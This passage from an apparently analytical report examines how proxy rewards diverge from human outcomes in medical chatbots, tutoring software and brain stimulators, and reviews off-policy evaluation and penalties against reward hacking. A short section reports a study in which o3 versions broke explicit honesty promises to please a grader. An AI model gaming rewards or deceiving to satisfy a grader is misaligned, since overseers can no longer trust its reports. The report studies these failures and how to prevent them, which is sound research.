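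Although the untrained model scored high, its answers were short and cautious and left out most of what the detailed checklists required. Still, two language models that compared the medical answers without a rubric usually chose the untrained model's, one in 66% and the other in 94% of the pairs where they reached a clear decision.

Outside medicine, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and by 7 in general conversation but rose by 16 in writing, where both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. Rubric training can therefore improve answers. Medicine may be an especially bad case because so many medical criteria can be met just by mentioning something.

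In this study too, a language model applied the clinicians' criteria to the answers. On conversations that doctors had already graded, the grading model agreed with a doctor only slightly less than doctors agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 would be perfect). The gap was wider for criteria about how detailed an answer should be (0.45 compared with 0.57), and excessive detail was one of the trained model's main faults. Modest grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large fall in appropriateness. However, neither rubric study measured whether people who received these answers would have made better or worse decisions.

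### Learning to please the grader

A model can pick up all of these habits without representing its grader, but training can also make its behaviour depend on what it has learned about the grader's criteria. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of these versions on invented documents about what the grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of trials when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

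## Is the human assessment itself the right target?

A patient's rating and a student's exam score are measurements too, so someone who defends a proxy reward can turn Goodhart's law against them. The objection runs as follows:

1. A human-assessed outcome stands in for something else, such as health or understanding.
2. It can therefore improve while that other thing stays the same or gets worse.
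3. So when a proxy reward and a human assessment disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong.
4. Designers therefore have no good reason to trust the human assessment more than the proxy.

The first three steps are right, and real cases support each one. The fourth does not follow from them, although it is sometimes uncomfortably close to the truth.

### A computer marked the exams too

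The "human return" in the North Carolina State course was the learning gain between two exams. Gao and colleagues mention in an appendix that a computer graded both exams by a fixed rubric, as it did the practice problems. No teacher judged whether a student understood probability, and the gain did not include the students' own opinions. The weak correlations between marks and gains therefore relate two automated measures, marks from practice that was often done with help and gains from unaided work before and after it.

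This does not make the learning gain a bad measure. But "human" here describes whom the result is about, and not who assesses it.

The learning gain would be fairly easy to exploit if designers trained a tutor on it. Of the 20 problems on the second exam, 14 resemble those on the first. If all 20 carry equal marks, raising students' success rate by 20 percentage points on the familiar problems adds 14 points to the exam score, while the same improvement on the six unfamiliar ones adds only 6. Training on the gain would therefore favour drilling the familiar types, much as teachers seem to have done in the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied.

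### Students who felt they had learned less

People can also be wrong about the direction of a change, even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. In the twelfth week of the course, each student attended one lecture and one active class, and the two instructors swapped methods between classes. In the lecture, the instructor solved example problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried the same problems in small groups, then the instructor gave them the same solutions.

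After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a multiple-choice test. One of the researchers had written the tests from a list of learning objectives, without seeing the slides.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. That is like an average student moving from the 50th percentile to the 68th on the test and to the 29th in the ratings.

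Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook a smooth explanation for their own understanding. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed. Students in the interviews took effective teaching to mean clear and smooth teaching. Those who thought the instructor taught effectively also rated their own learning about half a standard deviation higher. Once the researchers accounted for students' views of the instructor, the teaching method made no significant difference to how students rated their learning.

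Training a tutoring program on such ratings would therefore reward it for explaining everything fluently and no longer asking students to struggle. It would end up much like the simulated tutor that learned to hand out encouragement, even though its reward would come from real students' sincere answers.

The test in this experiment is also a stand-in. A reader of The Hechinger Report objected that the goal of a science class is for students to remember the basic concepts in later life, whatever career they choose. A multiple-choice test minutes after class can't measure that. The experiments on mixed and spaced practice suggest that a delayed test would favour the more effortful method, but this is an inference from other subjects and students.

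The mismatch also depends on the students. Medical students in a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, felt they learned more in the active sessions. People with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. But a student survey, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, was consistent with the Harvard result. In classes with little group activity, 77% said they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it.

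### Patients who preferred fewer good hours

In the ADAPT-PD trial, some patients' preferences conflicted with their own symptom diaries. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive to continuous stimulation even though their diaries showed less good time (hours of symptom control without troublesome dyskinesia) with adaptive stimulation.

The trial's other figures suggest that patients' preferences had very little relation to what they recorded in their diaries. Across the two adaptive modes, good time rose in 35 comparisons with continuous stimulation and fell in 29. The falls are 45% of the total, about the share one would expect if patients had accepted adaptive stimulation regardless of their good time.

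One explanation is that adaptive stimulation had benefits that the diary missed. The diary sorted each half-hour into a few categories, such as "off" or asleep, and researchers counted the good hours. A patient with 13 good hours in one stretch gets the same total as one whose 13 good hours are interrupted without warning six times a day. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that patients may have valued steadier symptoms, or a greater sense of confidence and control. Michal Gostkowski, who led Cleveland Clinic's part in the study, also says in *Trial*, the hospital's article for clinicians, that patients no longer have big peaks and valleys in their symptoms.

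Expectation could also explain the mismatch between patients' overall verdicts and their diaries, because the comparison with continuous stimulation was not blinded. Patients' scores on quality-of-life questionnaires did not change, which suggests that the diary did not miss a large benefit. But expectation should have improved the diaries as well, since patients filled them in themselves. It would explain the mismatch only if it influenced an overall verdict more than a half-hourly record, which is plausible but unproven.

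The diary could also have been inaccurate. Patients had 30 days to form an opinion of each mode, while the diary covered as few as three, so a few bad days could make a small gain look like a loss.

The strength of the preference is also uncertain. Medtronic counts the 98% of patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation as having preferred it, but those who went back to continuous stimulation had to leave the study, which gave anyone undecided a reason to stay. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, quotes the researchers as saying that "more than two-thirds" stated a strong or moderate preference. Busch and colleagues found a similar gap in their small unblinded study, where six of eight patients kept adaptive stimulation but only three had significantly better ratings in separate analyses of each patient.

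A blinded trial gives better evidence about the effect of expectation. In *Chronic adaptive versus conventional deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Isaias, Marceglia and colleagues describe a pilot trial in which 15 patients used each kind of stimulation at home for two weeks without knowing which was which. Eighty percent chose adaptive stimulation.

Marceglia, Isaias and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond UPDRS*, looked more closely at 11 patients from a pilot trial with this design, nine of whom chose adaptive stimulation. The diary showed a significant advantage for adaptive stimulation in only three of those nine, while a clinician's examination of their movement showed a significant advantage in six. So patients' preferences can disagree with their diaries even when they don't know which treatment they are getting. The trial was tiny and used a different device, and some patients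 may have guessed their treatment from how the stimulation felt. Still, the result makes it unlikely that expectation explains the whole mismatch in ADAPT-PD, and it suggests that three days of diary entries are a poor guide to what patients value.

### What goes wrong with ratings

Noise is the easiest fault to fix. Suppose a patient's ratings of the same stimulation policy vary from session to session with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 10-point scale. If the patient tries two policies for ten sessions each, the average ratings must differ by about 1.8 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Forty sessions each would halve that figure, but few patients would tolerate that many.

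Adding more sessions does not remove the effect of expectation, because the same hope can raise every rating. Blinding helps where it is possible, such as when a patient does not know which program an implant is running, but a student will almost certainly notice whether she is listening to a lecture or solving problems.

People's standards also shift. Reuell (2019), in *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think*, reports that overall course evaluations went up in the Harvard courses that switched to active learning, although students in the experiment had at first preferred lectures. Students may have learned to see effort as a sign of progress. Likewise, a patient used to good control might give a 6 to a session they would have given a 9 soon after surgery. A clinic that tested one policy in spring and another in autumn could mistake this shift for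 a difference between the policies, so alternating them is safer.

Another question is whom to ask. A clinician can compare a patient's movement with that of hundreds of others but sees it only during the appointment, whereas the patient knows what the rest of the week was like. A teacher may recognise a misunderstanding that the student is unaware of. Gao and colleagues leave open how to handle conflicting assessments from different people.

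Ratings can still be useful. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite several recent studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their stimulators by marking how they felt on a simple scale.

### How much is a faster hand worth?

Combining several measures reduces the dependence on any one of them, but somebody has to choose the weights. Gao and colleagues chose 50/25/25 for satisfaction, hand speed and tremor. Suppose two policies have these hypothetical scores, all out of 100 and with higher numbers better:

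| | Satisfaction | Hand speed | Freedom from tremor | Total at 50/25/25 | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 50 | 60 | 67.5 | 63.3 |
| Policy B | 60 | 70 | 70 | 65.0 | 66.7 |

Policy A scores higher than policy B with the researchers' weights but lower with equal weights. If hand speed and tremor share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when satisfaction has about 43% of the total weight. Which policy is better depends on how much each result matters, and a watchmaker and a retired singer might reasonably judge that differently. More testing would not settle the question, because the example already assumes that every score is exact.

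Gao and colleagues publish only the totals for their six policies, so readers can't try other weights. The worst policy for each patient would probably stay last after a modest change in the weights, but the order of the others, several of which had similar totals, may depend on them.

Marceglia and colleagues tried to make the weights less arbitrary. They converted each measure into multiples of the smallest change that patients would find meaningful, which they took to be 4.83 points on the clinician's scale and two hours of good time a day, and added the results. The combined score showed a significant advantage for adaptive stimulation in seven of the nine patients who chose it, more patients than either measure did alone.

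The conversion still depends on the choice of threshold. Using Medtronic's one hour instead of two would double the weight of the diary, the measure that matched these patients' preferences less often. The researchers also reported the score's success on the same 11 patients whose preferences they wanted to explain, so it needs to be tested on new patients.

Teachers face the same choice. McCarty told The Hechinger Report that he spends much more time lecturing in a course called "What is Life?", where the goal is to inspire students. For that goal, students' enjoyment of the course may be a better measure than the number of problems they can solve.

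### Better without being final

One measure can be better than another even if neither is perfect, so the last step of the objection is wrong. A human assessment deserves more trust than a proxy reward if it is closer to the outcome people want, it is harder to change without changing that outcome, and no system is being optimised for it.

By these standards, the exam in North Carolina was a better measure than the practice mark. Solving problems unaided is closer to the purpose of the course, a hint during practice can't directly produce a correct answer on the exam, and the software's reward did not include the exam score. Good time has similar advantages over beta power, since being able to move is a large part of what patients want from stimulation.

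The Harvard students' ratings do worse, because a polished delivery can raise them without any extra learning. A sincere human opinion can therefore be a worse target than a computer-graded test. A target's quality depends on how the measure responds when teaching or treatment changes, which researchers can study without a perfect measure. For example, they can give another test months later if a test and a feeling of learning disagree, or repeat a comparison with blinded patients and a longer diary if a diary and a preference disagree.

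This reply works best when the outcome is an ability. Deslauriers and McCarty, in their summary of the experiment, compare felt learning to a treatment that "just makes us feel like we are being cured". With an infection, feeling cured is obviously different from being cured. The difference is less obvious with Parkinson's disease, because feeling steady and in control is part of what the treatment is for. A patient may misjudge how fast her hand moves, but she can judge at least as well as any instrument whether she got through the day without worrying about the next "off" period. If she feels better only because she has high hopes for a new device, the improvement is still real to her, although it may fade and another new device might have had the same effect.

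The reply also depends on keeping the human assessment out of training, which may not last. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that patients' reports could help control adaptive stimulation as well as evaluate it. Gao and colleagues mention that estimates of human returns might one day help update policies. Either could improve treatment, but a rating that a system optimises becomes a proxy reward. A policy could then learn to make patients feel good in the few minutes before they give a score. A clinic that trains on ratings would need to check them against another outcome that it keeps out of training, such as a blinded examination or a diary kept at home.

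## Can the human outcome be estimated before a policy is used on people?

An approximate estimate is possible if earlier sessions recorded the human outcome and included the kinds of choices the new policy would make. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. It is attractive because measuring the human outcome of even one policy on people takes so long. In tests on patients' and students' records, the better methods ranked policies in roughly the right order but often failed to identify the best one.

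### Reweighting old records

Suppose a tutor sets each student two problems. Under the old policy, it tossed a coin before each problem to decide whether the student would work alone or get hints. Under a new policy, it would have students work alone 80% of the time. Nobody has used the new policy, but the old records contain every sequence of choices it could make, though in different proportions.

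Importance sampling corrects the proportions. For each choice in a record, the researcher divides the probability of that choice under the new policy by its probability under the old one. That gives 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for working alone and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for hints. The student's weight is the product of the ratios for the two choices in the record. The learning gains in this table are hypothetical.

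| First problem, second problem | Share of old records | Average learning gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, alone | 25% | 0.30 | 2.56 |
| Alone, hints | 25% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Hints, alone | 25% | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Hints, hints | 25% | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The average gain under the old policy was 0.21. Multiplying each gain by its weight before averaging gives 0.27, the expected gain under the new policy. For *N* sessions, the general formula is

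estimate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *w* × *G*ᴴ over all sessions

where *G*ᴴ is a session's human return and *w* is the product of π(*a*|*s*) / β(*a*|*s*) over its steps. Here π is the new policy and β is the old one. If the old policy never made a choice that the new one would make, no weight can fill the gap, because there are no records to reweight.

### One rating after 300 choices

The tutor makes 12 choices for each student, but the stimulator makes at least 300 in a session. Multiplying 300 ratios produces such unequal weights that, in practice, a few sessions would determine the estimate. Suppose an old policy chose between two currents with equal probability, and a new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. After 12 choices, 1,000 weighted sessions provide about as much information as 625 ordinary ones. After 300 choices, it takes about 129,000 weighted sessions to match one ordinary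 session.

The problem would be smaller if patients gave a separate rating at every step. A rating at the tenth step depends only on the first ten choices, so weighting it takes a product of only ten ratios. Gao and colleagues prove that weighting each step's reward in this way gives an estimate that varies no more than weighting the whole return at the end. They assume that the human rewards are not negative on average and that they tend to vary with the weights in a particular way. Their proof is also about the true rewards at each step, which nobody sees.

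Other standard estimators rely less on long products:

- Doubly robust methods start with a model's prediction of the return and use weights to correct the prediction's errors.
- Distribution-correction methods estimate how much more often the new policy would reach each combination of situation and action than the old policies did, and reweight by that single ratio.
- Fitted-Q evaluation learns, one step at a time, to predict the remaining return from each situation and action if the new policy took over from there.

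A single rating at the end also makes these methods harder to use, because a program that has to learn the value of each situation gets 299 zeros and then the rating.

### Spreading the rating over the session

Gao and colleagues therefore estimate the missing human rewards before they estimate the value of a policy. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network compresses the record of each step into a short list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that these numbers retain enough information to reconstruct the situations, the proxy rewards and the final human return.
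2. A second network reads the whole session, forwards and backwards, and assigns part of the human return to each step. Training penalises it if the discounted parts do not add up to the return that the researchers recorded.
3. Since infinitely many sets of parts have the right total, training also pushes similar steps towards similar parts. For each step, the method finds the steps in the records with the most similar compressed descriptions, and looks up the human returns of the sessions they came from.
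4. A standard estimator then uses the reconstructed parts as if they were observed rewards.

The target in the third step is (1 − γ) times the human return of each neighbour's session, where γ is the discount factor. A constant reward of that size would add up to the return, after discounting, if the session never ended. If γ is 0.99 and a step's three nearest neighbours came from sessions with returns of 60, 80 and 100, the step's reward is pulled towards 0.8. A step that resembles steps from good sessions therefore gets a larger reward, even if its own session ended badly.

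Gao and colleagues' method does not require the proxy reward to be correlated with the human outcome. The proxy helps to describe each step, but the rewards assigned to the steps must add up to the human return. They compared their method with one that does depend on the proxy, using the proxy reward as the human reward at every step and correcting the total at the last step. The stimulator's proxy rewards are all negative, so the final correction has to be larger than the human return. This alternative generally did worse in patients than placing the whole return on the last step.

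However, the method requires the records to contain something related to the outcome. The stimulator's records describe each situation only by the last ten readings of beta power. If a patient's tremor returns without changing those readings, a bad moment and a good one at the same current look identical, and the method gives them similar parts. Gao and colleagues show that steps from policies with similar human returns form clusters in the compressed records, and take this as support for the third step. But the clusters result partly from training the first network to reconstruct the human return.

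### Better rankings, but no better choice

Gao and colleagues tested the method on the six stimulation policies for each patient and on the four tutoring policies from the fifth year. For the tutor, they used records from 1,148 earlier students and compared the estimates with the learning gains of the 140 students who then used the policies.

The first figure in each pair below comes from placing the whole human return on the last step, and the second from spreading it over the session. Lower errors and higher rank correlations are better. The patient figures are this report's averages of the published results for the four patients.

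| Estimator | Error, patients | Rank correlation, patients | Error, students | Rank correlation, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.66 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.80 |
| Doubly robust | 1.12 → 0.21 | 0.56 → 0.73 | 1.03 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.53 |
| Distribution correction | 2.28 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 2.33 → 1.01 | 0.33 → 0.53 |
| Fitted-Q | 0.76 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.47 |

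Spreading the return improved every average. With importance sampling, the version that relied on the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.47 for students, also well below 0.80. These results are good evidence that the reconstruction recovers useful information from a single late outcome, but they come from four patients and one course.

A clinic or university usually wants to know which policy to use, and the method did not help with that choice. Regret is the share of the best policy's human return lost by using the policy with the highest estimate. For patients, average regret was about 4 to 6% whether or not the method spread the return. For students, it was 37 to 41% with the method and 36 to 45% without it.

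Gao and colleagues attribute the patients' low regrets to clinical screening, which had left several policies with similar human returns. These regrets also warrant some caution, because most methods show a regret of about 8% for patient 2, but no single policy in that patient's published results would produce that loss.

Similar returns can't explain a loss of 41% in tutoring. With four policies, the rank correlation of 0.80 means that two neighbours were swapped in an otherwise correct order. If the method chose the wrong policy, it must have swapped the best and the second best. Swapping the two worst policies would give the same correlation but wouldn't change which policy students get.

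The first network can also predict the human return without the other three steps. Its errors were large, but it had the lowest regret of any method in both experiments, about 2% for patients and 28% for students. The figure for students is very uncertain, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. Still, these results don't show that the full method chooses better policies than its first step alone.

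### HOPE and the nine estimators

Ge Gao, a co-author of that work, also led two related projects. One of them, *HOPE* (Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2023), likewise spreads a final outcome over the steps, but revises each step's share only at critical moments, when the choice of action made a large difference to the predicted outcome. It replaces the first guess at those moments with an average from similar moments in the five most similar records. It then uses a form of importance sampling that divides by the total weight, which makes the estimates steadier but slightly biased.

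The researchers tested HOPE on a probability tutor that 1,307 students used over seven semesters. They used data from the first six semesters to estimate the learning gains of four policies, then compared the estimates with the results from the seventh. Three of the policies came from reinforcement learning, and the fourth was an expert policy that chose at random among teaching methods experts considered sound.

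None of nine standard estimators identified the best of four policies. One gave all four the same value. The other eight each ranked highest a policy whose true learning gain was 46% or 60% below the best, and predicted that it would beat the expert policy by a statistically significant margin. When students used those policies, the difference from the expert policy was not significant.

HOPE correctly selected the only policy that did significantly better than the expert policy (p = 0.04). It predicted an average learning gain of 0.176 for that policy, and the students' actual average was 0.167. HOPE was less accurate for the expert policy, predicting 0.008 when the actual average was 0.054.

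This is the most encouraging result for choosing a policy from old records, but it is only one correct choice among four policies. Three simplified versions of HOPE made the same choice, including one that averaged over randomly selected records instead of similar ones, so the result doesn't show that the search for similar moments is necessary. Plain importance sampling had the same rank correlation as HOPE, 0.8, but chose a policy 46% below the best.

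HOPE's other tests concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a simulation of intensive care, it had the lowest average error. The researchers also used real hospital records to rank five treatment policies, and HOPE's ranking agreed best with their measure of the policies' success. But no patient had been treated under any of those policies, so that measure was also an estimate from the records. It was the rate of septic shock, the most severe stage, among patients whose doctors had happened to treat them much as the policy would have. Those patients may have been less ill to begin with.

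### Choosing for someone new

A policy that is best on average may be wrong for a particular student. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to choose a policy for each student from only their first interactions with the tutor. Their method groups past students by those early interactions, adds artificial records to small groups, and estimates which policy would most improve on the old one in each group. A new student gets the policy chosen for the most similar group.

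In the North Carolina State course, the method found four groups of students. It reportedly raised learning gains by 208% compared with the lecturers' policy and by 136% compared with the best policies that existing methods chose. Nearly all of the advantage over existing methods came from two small groups: students who moved rapidly from question to question and students who overused hints. Their average learning gains (apparently in hundredths) were 24.0 and 31.7, respectively, under the policies that the new method chose, and −11.7 and −19.9 under those that existing methods chose.

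In the test semester, these groups had 12 and 6 students, split among four policies. If the split was even, each average is based on about three students in the first group and one or two in the second. The other 122 students did about as well under the new method's choices as under the best choices of existing methods.

The tutor assigned policies at random, and the researchers afterwards looked at the students who happened to have received the policy that the method would have chosen. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the groups are far too small to support a figure like 136%. The finding that struggling students are more sensitive to the choice of policy is plausible and worth testing in a larger trial.

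In a simulated sepsis experiment with records from 5,000 patients, sorting the patients into groups gave estimates with an error of 0.006, compared with 0.046 for the best standard method. With 10,000 records, grouping and the best standard method both had an error of 0.022, and the policies they chose were almost equally successful.

### When live tests confirmed the estimates

In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues used old records to choose policies for an educational game, then tried the most promising ones on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy improved the researchers' measure of achievement by 32% over random and expert policies.

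*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes a much larger test on an online science platform. When a student answered a question incorrectly, the software chose at random among several kinds of help, such as a hint or a relevant paragraph from the lesson. The researchers used the records to find the best help for each question. They estimated that giving this help would raise the share of biology students who got the question right on a second attempt from 55 to 66%. In a live comparison, the share rose from 59 to 68%, and it also rose in the other five courses. About 68,000 students took part in the live tests.

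The conditions were ideal for estimation because the software had made millions of choices, each with a known probability. The researchers also treated each choice separately, so they didn't need to multiply long series of ratios.

But all the outcomes came from the software's log, so this success was in estimating a proxy. In biology, how well a type of help got students through a second attempt was almost uncorrelated with how well it helped them on the next question (a correlation of 0.04). The researchers therefore gave 60% of the weight in their final reward to an estimate of the student's ability over the whole session. Even an accurate estimate of either measure would not show how students would do on an unaided exam.

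### What the records leave out

Outcomes are harder to estimate from hospital records, because doctors choose treatments partly for reasons that nobody writes down. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examined this problem using records from 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The study used reinforcement learning to produce policies for prescribing drugs that prevent blood clots, and estimated whether patients would have been less disabled under those policies.

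The learned policy differed so much from what doctors had done that importance sampling was useless. After weighting, the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the records, or about 94 patients. Fitted-Q evaluation suggested a small improvement over doctors' decisions, and this improvement became highly significant (p = 0.0002) when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration. But a patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the estimated improvement fell by three-quarters and was no longer significant. The subtraction may also have removed about a quarter of any real benefit, too little to explain the fall.

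The reward in that study was based on a real human outcome, so replacing a proxy with the outcome does not guarantee a sound estimate. Sound estimates are easier to get for the tutor and the stimulator because software chose every action and recorded the information it used. Their records still have gaps. For example, the stimulator never went below the minimum current that clinicians had set, so its records can't show how a policy that went lower would affect patients.

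A measure of uncertainty would help clinicians see when the evidence is this thin. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) developed confidence intervals for estimated policy values, using additional data to supplement the records. In simulations and on hospital data, their intervals consistently included the true value, unlike those from earlier methods.

Researchers often check an estimate by calculating it in several ways. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) warns against ignoring the assumptions that estimators share just because their results agree. In the test of HOPE, for example, eight estimators predicted significant improvements that did not occur. Zhao places estimation from records halfway up a ladder of evidence, below stress tests and prospective trials in which people use the policy.

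### When the estimate becomes the target

Gao and colleagues use their method only to evaluate policies, and their stimulation policies still learned from beta power. An accurate estimate of the human return can be used to reject a bad policy, but it can't make training produce a good one. If training has produced six poor policies, the one with the highest estimated return will still be poor.

Related methods use people's judgements in training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies importance weights to language models. As training changes the model, the method gives more weight to old human comparisons of answers the current model would be likely to produce, and it recalculates the learned reward after each update. This avoids collecting new judgements, but it works only if the original model could have produced every answer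 the new one might give.

An estimate used to choose policies also becomes a proxy. Suppose 100 tutoring policies are equally good and each estimate of the learning gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the policy with the highest estimate will appear about 0.25 better than it is, or about 0.13 better if there are only six policies. This is regressional Goodhart, and it wastes effort without making students worse off.

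Training a policy to maximise the estimate is riskier than using the estimate to choose from a list, because the search covers more options. It can find choices that look good only because the records contain few examples of them, or because the model behind the estimate is wrong about them.

In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) train tutoring policies from logged data. Their reward is zero if a student fails a problem and rises with the problem's difficulty if the student succeeds. On four large sets of records, the trained policies had higher estimated rewards than the policies that produced the records. Girard and colleagues compare several estimators to check reliability, and they state that the reward does not directly measure learning. The reported improvement is therefore an estimate of a proxy, and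 training had maximised that kind of estimate. To find out whether students learn more, a school would have to use the policy with new students and give them an exam that was not used to choose the policy.

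## What reduces the damage when training has to use a proxy?

A policy that learns from every step needs a reward at every step, and people can't supply one that often. Designers who use a proxy instead can keep the policy close to behaviour that people have already tried, optimise it less, forbid some actions or improve the reward signal. Organisations can also measure the human outcome separately and withdraw a policy that makes it worse. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations and language models, and each remedy requires some knowledge of the outcome that the proxy replaced.

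### Staying close to the base policy

A correlated proxy has proved itself only under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when a new policy divides its time differently from the base policy. They prove this lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

Δtrue ≥ (Δproxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

- Δproxy is the new policy's average proxy reward minus the base policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy.
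- Δtrue is the same quantity for the true reward.
- *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. For each combination of situation and action, square the new policy's share of time and divide by the base policy's share. Add up the results and subtract 1.

The proof starts by scaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus an error with mean 0 and variance 1 − *r*². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing how a policy divides its time can shift the mean of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². The error can therefore contribute at most √((1 − *r*²) × χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

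Training then maximises the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where the penalty weight λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²). In the example with states A, B and C, λ is about 0.41. The base policy spends 1% of its time in C, so a policy that stays there permanently has a χ² divergence of 1/0.01 − 1 = 99.

| Policy | Proxy reward | Divergence | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
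|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.515 | 0 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Always A | 1 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 96% A, 4% C | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Always C | 2 | 99 | −4.38 | −3 |

The policy in the third row has the highest proxy reward after the penalty of any possible policy. It still visits C about four times as often as the base policy, so the penalty has not removed the exploit. However, the penalty has changed the result from disastrous to a sizeable improvement.

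This calculation used the correct value of *r*, but designers would have to estimate it. If their sample of the base policy's behaviour happened to miss C, they would measure a correlation of exactly 1, because the two rewards are equal in A and B, and would set the penalty to zero. Training would then push the policy straight to C, unless they also barred it from any state missing from the sample. The bound does require this, because it covers only policies that stay within situations and actions the base policy sometimes reaches.

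### Why the penalty is on occupancy

Developers of language models commonly penalise changes in action probabilities, because these are easy to calculate. But small changes can accumulate over a long session. Suppose a controller has a 0.01% chance at each step of making an error that lasts for the rest of the session. Over 300 steps, the chance of the error is 3%. If training raises the chance per step to 1%, the action probabilities change by only about one percentage point, but the chance over the session rises to 95%. An occupancy measure reflects this increase because it includes the time spent in the resulting bad state.

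Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is a case in which the penalised reward rises while the true reward falls, so the penalty can't guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ once a conversation continues or the model uses tools.

The chi-squared divergence also penalizes a shift toward rare situations more heavily than the usual alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy that always stays in C, the KL divergence is the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. If C were 100 times rarer under the base policy, the KL divergence would only double, while √χ² would rise tenfold.

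The next table gives the results from the blood sugar, pandemic and traffic simulations. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence. The last column, calculated from the published medians, shows how far the occupancy penalty closed the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

| Simulation | Base policy | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy | Gap closed |
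|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | −72,600 | −74,800 | −47,600 | 86% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | 11% |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | 84% |

Training without a penalty had made all three outcomes far worse than the base policy's. The occupancy penalty improved all three over the base policy. The penalty on action probabilities prevented the severe declines but improved only the traffic policy.

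These are best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty weights and reported the best one for each method. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that choosing the weight by the true reward is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They also found that some trained policies still visited situations the base policy had never reached, because the neural network that estimates the divergence had not trained long enough to detect them all. Training it longer reduced the problem.

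Liu and colleagues' own method considers every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This gives a tighter bound. In the A, B and C example, it raises the guaranteed true reward for staying in A from 0.60 to 0.63, and for staying in C from −4.38 to −3, which is the exact value. In their simulations, it produced better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It still depends on *r*, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They picked the value that gave the best worst-case result, which does not require knowing the true reward.

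Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether a suitable penalty weight exists. In four small grid-based games, they looked for a weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that hacked the reward. In one game, no weight worked in any of ten training runs, whichever penalty or type of policy they used. In another, a suitable weight existed in 40 to 100% of runs.

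This is a real warning, but the test is harsher than training because it ranks only three finished policies. Training can also produce a policy in between, such as the one that spends 96% of its time in A.

Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering what the policy learns from instead. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their software trains one copy of the policy with that experience and another without it. It scores both copies using its current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four grid-based games and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. But the software first needs examples free of hacking, and detection became less reliable when the researchers changed only the appearance of one game. The software also can't detect an omission present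 from the start, so if the early examples score a session by beta power alone, tremor will not lower the score.

Staying close to the base policy rules out large improvements that require unfamiliar behaviour, which may be why the pandemic policy achieved so little of the possible gain. It also doesn't protect against the base policy's faults. If a tutor's old routine taught students badly, a new policy can meet the guarantee by teaching just as badly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy meeting the guarantee will be close to the best possible if the base policy already was, but they can't promise this when the base policy is poor.

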